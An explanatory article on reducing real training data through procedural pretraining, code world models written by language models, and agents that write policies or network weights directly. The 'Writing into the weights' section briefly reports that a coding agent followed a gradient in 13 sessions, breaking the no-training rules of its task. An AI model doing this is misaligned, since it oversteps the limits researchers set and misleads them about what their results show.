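TabPFN-3.5 improved on its predecessor for every type of data in that benchmark. Tuned conventional networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-ordered tables with no more than 100,000 rows. The architecture changed at the same time, so the new generator may account for only part of the improvement.

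Real data still matters because engineers can learn from failures on real tables what the generator is missing. It can also be used directly in training. Prior Labs says the default classifier of an earlier version, TabPFN-2.5, was fine-tuned on real data. Tabular foundation models also don't always outperform older methods. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports similar performance in medicine.

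### Lists and brackets before language

Nobody can write a generator for everything that people write about. Procedural pretraining is less ambitious, because it uses artificial data only as a warm-up before real text. In Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, one kind of warm-up sequence looks like this:

1 2 | 2 3 | 1 2 3

The model receives two lists and must output their union, without repeats and in order of first appearance. Only the last three numbers count towards its loss. In other sequences, it must sort a list, remove duplicates or continue a string of nested brackets such as ([{}]).

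The use of brackets comes from earlier work on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Jiang and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that a token of formal language was more useful than a token of natural language for training a model with a billion parameters.

Jiang and colleagues gave small models up to 20 million tokens of abstract sequences, followed by 655 million tokens of web text, 1 billion of code or 1.6 billion of mathematics problems. They used two designs. The additive design keeps the amount of real data fixed and tests whether a warm-up improves the model. The substitutive design reduces the real data until the model only just matches one that had all of it and no warm-up. A few million artificial tokens improved the results in all three domains, and they also replaced a surprising amount of real data:

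| Real data | Artificial tokens | Share of real data still needed | Real tokens saved per artificial token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.1 million | 55% | About 140 |
| Code | 2.1 million | 67% | About 150 |
| Mathematics | 10.4 million | 86% | About 22 |

More artificial data did not always help. When the warm-up task was taking unions or removing duplicates, later results on web text were best if the model had learned the task moderately well, and got worse if it had trained on it too much. With sorting, the results kept improving as the model trained more on the task.

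### Does the head start last?

The savings were smaller in a larger experiment. With 1.3 billion parameters and 82 million artificial tokens, the model still needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code. That is about 26 and 30 real tokens saved per artificial one, though a shorter warm-up might have worked as well. The benefit in the additive design showed no clear trend with size. It is measured here in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

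| Parameters | Real data | Perplexity without warm-up | Perplexity with warm-up | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.6 billion tokens of web text | 40.3 | 39.0 | 3% |
| 350 million | 4.8 billion tokens of code | 4.97 | 4.62 | 7% |
| 1.3 billion | 6.6 billion tokens of web text | 28.8 | 27.3 | 5% |
| 1.3 billion | 10.5 billion tokens of code | 3.45 | 3.36 | 3% |

These training runs were short, and a head start matters more in a short run. The largest model was trained on only about five tokens of web text per parameter.

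Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained for much longer. Their models have 254 million parameters and read about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, or roughly 400 per parameter. The warm-up consisted of 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, which a generator built from 247 rules of logic. For example, given "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F", the model must write the next step, "Q or P". Cheng and colleagues compared this with equally long warm-ups on brackets and on lists:

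| Warm-up | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Lists (sorting, unions, removing duplicates) | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.07 | 87.4% |

All three warm-ups reduced perplexity by less than 1%, so their effect on general text prediction had almost disappeared. The logic warm-up had a much larger effect on the 17 tasks, which include word forms and reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues report that the model with the logic warm-up reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a warm-up. But the model without a warm-up finished at 77.3%, so either it passed 80% earlier and then declined, or it never reached 80%, in which case the actual difference in tokens is unknown.

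The accuracy figures warrant caution. Cheng and colleagues did only one full run per warm-up, and they kept only tasks on which at least one model with a warm-up reached 80%, which would have excluded any task that only the ordinary model mastered. The poor result for lists may not count against Jiang and colleagues' method, because 2.5 billion tokens is more than 100 times the longest warm-up in their main experiments, and they had found that too much practice can hurt.

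### Facts or habits?

The lists and brackets contain no facts about the world. Before training on real text, both teams also replace the model's token embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol, with random ones. Whatever the model retains from the artificial data must therefore be a way of processing sequences.

Jiang and colleagues studied these habits in very small models. In one task, the model reads 30 markers, each with a value, and must recall the value of one of them. Accuracy was 11% without a warm-up and 98% after a warm-up on nested brackets. This makes sense because closing a bracket also requires looking back for the matching item. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each warm-up sequence, accuracy fell to 10%, so the order of the symbols matters and not just their frequency. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit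 across the tasks, so the warm-up does more than give the weights a convenient size.

A warm-up can also hurt performance. Models without one scored 83% at sorting, but those first trained on copying scored only 20%. On the recall task, keeping the whole model after the copying warm-up gave 19%, while keeping only the attention layers and resetting the rest gave 99%. The attention layers had learned something general, but the other layers were apparently too specialised in copying.

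Which layers carry the benefit of the warm-up depends on the type of real data. For pure code it was mainly the attention layers, and for ordinary language the feed-forward layers. Keeping only the feed-forward layers reduced the web text needed from 55% to 42%. Mathematics word problems and code with comments did best with both kinds of layer. The result for language is puzzling because researchers believe that feed-forward layers store facts, and the warm-up data contains no facts.

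Layers from different models can work together. Jiang and colleagues combined attention layers trained to remove duplicates with feed-forward layers trained to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. After further training on each of four tasks, the combined model averaged 89%, compared with 81% for the best single source. These layers are closer to reusable modules than groups of neurons that researchers have tested only by switching them off, although the layers still needed further training to work together.

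The skills a model learns from artificial data can't replace facts missing from its real training text. A model that matches an ordinary one's average loss with 55% of the text has not been trained on the other 45%. If someone's birthplace appears only there, the model won't learn it from artificial lists and brackets. TabPFN largely avoids this problem because its user provides the facts of the case in the table.

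## Can knowledge be written in as programs or weights instead of being learned?

Invented tables and nested brackets are still training examples that a network has to learn from. Someone who knows how a thing works could instead write that knowledge into the system, as a program or as weights. Until recently this took too much work for anything complicated. Few people would write thousands of lines to describe how a video game behaves, and nobody knew which weights would make a language model multiply. Language models that write code have made both approaches practical. Researchers have used them to write models of an environment, rules for acting in one, and new parts of a neural network.

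### A video game as hundreds of small programs

A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. An AI system can plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them. Most world models are neural networks that need a great deal of experience to train. An earlier system, WorldCoder, had a language model write the world model as a single Python program, which worked for simple games on a grid. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to Atari games by splitting the program into hundreds of small ones.

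The language model, GPT-4o, receives short stretches of recorded play as text. It suggests causes for each change and turns each suggestion into a program. One of these programs sets the player's vertical speed to −6 if the player presses "fire" while standing on a platform. PoE-World converts this into a probability distribution, with a peak at −6 and a little probability on every other speed. When the condition doesn't hold, the program gives every speed the same probability. PoE-World then multiplies the predictions together:

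p(next state | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · … · pₙ^θₙ,

where pᵢ is one program's prediction and θᵢ sets how much it counts. The recordings determine the weights θ, and PoE-World deletes any program whose weight falls below 0.01.

Suppose the player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One rule, with weight 1, says that pressing "left" sets the speed to −2, and gives the three speeds probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Another, with weight 2, says that touching a wall sets the speed to 0, and gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. If the player presses "left" against a wall, the model raises each rule's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies them, which gives 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225, 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.0405 and 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. Dividing each product by their sum gives 5.2%, 94.5% and 0.3%, so the model predicts that the player will stop. Away from the wall, the wall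 rule gives every speed the same probability and so doesn't affect the prediction.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the system a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game and then let it play for at most 3,000 steps. The demonstrations showed how the games work, not how to win. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstration never scored a point. They compared the result with WorldCoder and with PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error. They also rearranged both games, for example by giving Pong three balls and three opponents, and provided no new demonstrations for these versions:

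| | Pong | Rearranged Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Rearranged Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. PoE-World loses by about 21 to 9, a score of about −12, but PPO needs more than a million steps to overtake it.

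In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player has collected a key. PoE-World's planner reached the key in only five of nine attempts, and PPO never collected it. The comparison is a little unfair to PPO, which has to discover that the key is worth points, while the planner searches for a route to an object it is given.

In PoE-World, a language model supplies the behaviour of objects that have already been identified. Its programs work from a list of objects with their positions and speeds, not from pixels. A tool called OCAtari extracts this list from the game's memory. OCAtari made so many mistakes that the team had to repair it by hand for each game, so they tested only two games. The team also wrote the function that decides whether two objects are touching.

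### An accurate model that loses games

PoE-World also learns hard constraints, such as that the player's feet must line up with the top of a conveyor belt. With these constraints, the planner succeeded in five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge, up from two, while the model's prediction accuracy hardly changed (0.30 to 0.31). Nine attempts is a very small sample, but a larger study found the same mismatch between accuracy and usefulness.

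*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026) uses a small chess-like game with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, but about half of those between competent players. Developers usually accept a code world model if it correctly predicts every move in a sample of random games. A model without the extra rule passes this test if the rule decides none of the sampled games. With 40 games, the chance of that is (1 − 0.025)^40, or about 36%.

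The incomplete model was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner considered, but it still lost to an opponent that planned with the true rules. It scored 40.4% over 2,400 games, compared with 49.5% for equal players. Models that GPT-5.4 mini wrote from the incomplete rules scored only 34.5%, even counting just those that passed the test. The models got few positions wrong, but those positions decided games.

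Aguilar Martín expresses the expected harm as

(loss in play if the rule is missing) × (1 − r)^N,

where r is the chance that a random game reveals the rule and N is the number of games checked. Here that is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.03. Checking 200 games would nearly eliminate the risk, but if r were 0.001, even 3,000 games would miss the rule 5% of the time. It is more efficient to test the model on games that a good player would play. In another game, built to defeat random testing, replacing one of 2,000 random games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the error.

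A written model can also be wrong throughout. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, tested six methods, including PoE-World, on four tasks with continuous movement. One task involved an arm with two joints. If the links have lengths l₁ and l₂ and the joints are at angles a and b, the fingertip is at

(l₁ cos a + l₂ cos(a + b), l₁ sin a + l₂ sin(a + b)).

All six methods, with each of three language models, wrote programs that moved the fingertip as if it were a free point on a plane. Such programs often fit a single small step, but no choice of constants makes their formula correct. Across the four tasks, planning with PoE-World's models succeeded 23% to 30% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 23% for planning with a program that predicts that nothing ever moves.

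### Skipping the practice

Many environments for training AI systems are programs, so a correct world model already exists as source code. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (November 2026) gave this code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. The agent reads the code and writes a policy, a program that chooses each action. It can run the policy and revise it based on what went wrong. The finished policy receives the same observations as the trained systems it competes with, and it runs without the language model.

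In DoorKey, a small grid task, a player has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent needed 1,789 steps of play to produce a policy that succeeded at least 80% of the time, while DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model and practises inside it, needed 400,000 steps. The agent's total appears to include the 100 games used to confirm the policy's success. Those games would then average fewer than 18 steps each, so nearly all of the agent's play probably went to checking a policy that already worked.

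BabyAI is a set of similar grid tasks in which the player follows written instructions. The agent's policies succeeded in 100% of test games on all six tasks without any demonstrations. The best trained system averaged 65% with the full set of demonstrations.

The agent did much worse at controlling simulated bodies from recorded data. On nine walking and running tasks, its policies averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best trained method. On six tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a network that imitated the recordings.

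Zhang and colleagues also repeated some of the tests without the source code. The agent then had only the task description, the public documentation and feedback from its attempts, or recorded data in the Kitchen tasks:

| Task | Trained system | Agent without source code | Agent with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four grid tasks (success, %) | 28.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Four StarCraft battles (wins, %) | 42.7 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
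| Two-legged walker (score) | 208.8 | 236.0 | 295.6 |
| Kitchen tasks, few complete demonstrations (score) | 59.9 | 40.9 | 96.2 |

With the source code, the average result was better in eight of the 16 tasks that allowed practice, the same in five and slightly worse in three. On the grid tasks, the agent kept its whole advantage in success rate without the code. The code mattered most in Kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several jobs, such as moving a kettle. The agent couldn't practise there, and the recordings didn't show which job had earned each reward, but the source code contained the rules for that.

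### Writing into the weights

A policy written in Python stays outside the neural network, but skills can also be written into the network's weights. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (November 2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, do this for two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The agent added attention heads and neurons to the existing layers, and in 54 of 55 sessions it left all the original weights unchanged.

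A gate controls when the new parts act. If h is the list of activations at some position, a layer with a new part n(h) computes

output = original output + g(h)·n(h).

A simple gate is g(h) = max(0, w·h − b), where the agent chooses w and b so that w·h exceeds b only when the prompt has the right form. Suppose b = 4. If w·h is 5 on a multiplication prompt, the gate is 1 and the new part acts fully. If w·h is 1 on a news article, the gate is exactly 0 and the layer's output is unchanged.

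Each session had a limit of 50 passes, and in each pass the agent could run the model on up to 512 prompts. Reading the weights and calculating with them did not count toward this limit. The agent could see practice problems, but for the hidden validation problems it received only an accuracy score for each length or type. It did not use backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how to adjust a network's weights, and it never fitted weights to the correct answers.

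"Without training" is slightly too strong, though. An audit found that 21 of the 55 sessions set some constants by a small numerical search. In 13 of those 21, the agent followed a gradient, which technically broke the rules. None of the searches used the answers to the tasks.

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 24 reasoning tasks, scored here so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. Adding modules for six of the tasks, including tracking objects that people keep swapping and working out who is lying, raised Qwen's score from 19.95 to 41.05. A version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters scored at most 35.01. The modules added 21.10 points out of a possible 21.37 for those six tasks. Results on the other 18 tasks did not change, so the modules added six narrow skills without improving the model's reasoning in general.

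In multiplication, the agent could run the models only on numbers with up to six digits, but the final test used numbers with up to 20. Its modules got every test problem right at the lengths the original models could not handle. Rivadeneira Quintero also trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights fitted to examples, on as many practice problems as the agent's budget allowed. The LoRA scored 1.3% in Qwen and 2.1% in Gemma. It had to infer a method from short examples, while the agent could write down the method that children learn in school. On new BIG-Bench Hard problems with familiar wording, the LoRA often did as well as the modules, scoring 99.9% on the task about liars in Qwen. When the wording changed, its score fell to 55.8%, while the modules stayed at 100%.

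### Failures, and help from the manual

Five of the 50 sessions for these tasks reached a 12-hour limit without producing a module. Four of the 45 modules from the other sessions had small side effects. One of these changed the most likely next token at 44 of every 10,000 positions in unrelated text. None of the four went into the combined models, whose predictions on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text were identical to those of the unmodified models at the same numerical precision.

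The skills depend heavily on the form of the prompt. An early module for tracking objects did no better than the original model on three objects when Rivadeneira Quintero changed the sentence structure. Later agents were warned about such changes, and their modules mostly kept working, but nobody has tested the modules on freely worded prompts. The skills also depend on the hardware. On a laptop, three of Qwen's five multiplication modules had no effect on one example that they had solved on the original machines.

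The agent also worked from a manual that recorded lessons from earlier sessions. For the multiplication, object-tracking and liar tasks, the manual gave the algorithm and the positions in the prompt that could trigger the gate. The algorithm for the liar task, for instance, is to answer yes if the number of words about lying is even. The official sessions on these three tasks therefore show that a new agent can turn a known design into working weights, but not that it can find the design.

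For two other tasks, following walking directions and evaluating true-or-false expressions, the manual gave only a description of what the module had to compute and general advice on building gates. Seventeen of 20 sessions on these tasks produced a module, and those modules averaged 100% on the final test. This is good evidence that the agent can design such circuits itself, although it probably knew both algorithms from its training, since they are standard programming exercises.

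### Is the data gone, or only elsewhere?

DreamerV3 learned only from its 400,000 steps. GPT-6 Astra was trained on an enormous amount of text and code before its 1,789 steps began, so the coding agent used far more data in total. The same is true of every system in this section. They replace data from the task with data used to train the language model.

The language models seem to contribute knowledge of particular subjects as well as skill in writing code. GPT-6 Astra solved the grid tasks without being given their source code, but these are public benchmarks whose code was probably in its training data. When Aguilar Martín withheld the rules of a tic-tac-toe variant, two of five attempts still produced a correct model. For two less familiar games, all the attempts failed.

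Bai and Xiong used such knowledge deliberately. Before showing a language model any task, they asked it to list 24 general mechanisms from standard mechanics and robotics. With that list in the prompt, one model, Qwen3-Coder, went from 16% to 84% success on the two-jointed arm. The measurements were the same in both cases, and the missing formula came from textbooks in the model's training data.

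*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in exactly this role, as a prior over short probabilistic programs of the kind Russell favours. As with AI-supplied priors for clinical trials, what the model learned from its training text replaces cases that would otherwise have to be collected. Each task, including one in which a robot searched a room for an apple, needed only ten demonstrations. Curtis and colleagues altered their grid tasks so that the model couldn't simply have memorised them, and the programs still did at least as well as the alternatives. However, the altered tasks were still set in grids, and the model's training text surely included descriptions of walls, keys and doors.

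Relying on a language model's training data instead of collecting data for each task can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the total amount of data. One language model can serve thousands of tasks, so each new task needs little additional data. Text about mechanics is also much easier to collect than data from a robot falling.

Written rules can also replace the games a learner would otherwise need to work out those rules. The chess-like game, without the extra rule, was published after GPT-5.4's training data ended, and the model could not state its rules when asked. When given a page of rules, GPT-5.4 mini produced a world model that passed the test in four of five attempts. The training data supplied only the ability to turn rules into code.

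### When there is no code and no known algorithm

Language models have been poor at extracting new rules from examples. Aguilar Martín left the rule about counting pieces out of the instructions and supplied example games instead. In 120 attempts with two sizes of GPT-5.4, none of the resulting programs contained the rule. In another test, the models still missed it after seeing 54 moves from real games that demonstrated it. When one sentence of instructions stated the rule, GPT-5.4 mini encoded it on the first attempt, which Aguilar Martín calls "translation, not inference". Newer, stronger models may infer more, but nobody has repeated this test with them.

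Having the source code for a task doesn't make the task easy if nobody knows a good method. A physics simulator's code determines what happens when a leg pushes against the ground, but it doesn't specify how to walk. On the two-legged walker, Zhang and colleagues' agent needed 529,773 steps to reach the target score, not much less than PPO's 633,333. It had to adjust its rules by trial and error, much as a trained system adjusts its weights.

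On one running task, the agent stopped writing rules and fitted a standard statistical model to the recordings. That model did about as well as the best trained method when both had only 1% of the data. With all the data, the agent scored 42.7 and the best trained method scored 49.1.

Perception is even harder to write down. Nobody knows how to write out an algorithm for recognising a pedestrian. PoE-World avoided the problem by reading the objects from the game's memory, and Curtis and colleagues' robot relied on an object detector that other researchers had trained. Knowledge can replace training examples for the parts of a task that people can already describe, but the rest still depends on learned networks.

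### Do the written parts have definite meanings?

Written programs and modules do well on two of the four tests for a meaningful variable. The system uses them, because the code or the new weights compute the output, and many are separable. Switching off Rivadeneira Quintero's modules restores the original model's behaviour, and several can share one model without interfering with each other, although in Gemma none of the multiplication modules worked alongside the object-tracking modules. PoE-World's rules are easy to delete one at a time, but their weights were fitted together, so deleting one can leave the others badly balanced.

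Identifiability is no easier than for learned variables. Suppose a player in a recording always touches a ladder and a platform at the same moment, and then starts to climb. PoE-World may contain one program that attributes the climbing to the ladder and another that attributes it to the platform. If both make the same prediction p, their product is

p^θ₁ · p^θ₂ = p^(θ₁ + θ₂).

The recordings determine only the sum of the weights. The model could fit them just as well by putting all the weight on the platform, and would then predict that a player on any platform can climb. Someone reading the programs could notice this mistake, which is an advantage over a neural network, but they could also miss it in a world model of more than 4,000 lines, like the one for Montezuma's Revenge.

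Naming a variable in code doesn't guarantee that it represents what the name suggests either, because Python runs the same whatever a variable is called. The programs for the two-jointed arm contained a variable for the fingertip, but it behaved like a loose point. In PoE-World, "player" refers to whatever the OCAtari detector puts in that category, so a detection error changes what every rule about the player means.

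Readable algorithms do help people find errors that tests miss. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent also wrote modules for addition, and all ten were perfect on 3,000 random problems each. The agent's reports on its designs nevertheless describe a flaw. To decide whether to carry a 1, each module looks back over a limited number of columns. In

55,555,555,555 + 44,444,444,445 = 100,000,000,000,

the carry starts in the last column and passes through ten columns whose digits add up to 9. A module that looks back over only eight columns can miss it. The chance that eight given columns of random digits all add up to 9 is one in 100 million, so random tests would almost never reveal the problem.

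This kind of inspection covers only what the agent wrote. The 1.5 billion original weights still turn the prompt into the activations that the gates and new heads read, and those weights are as hard to interpret as before.
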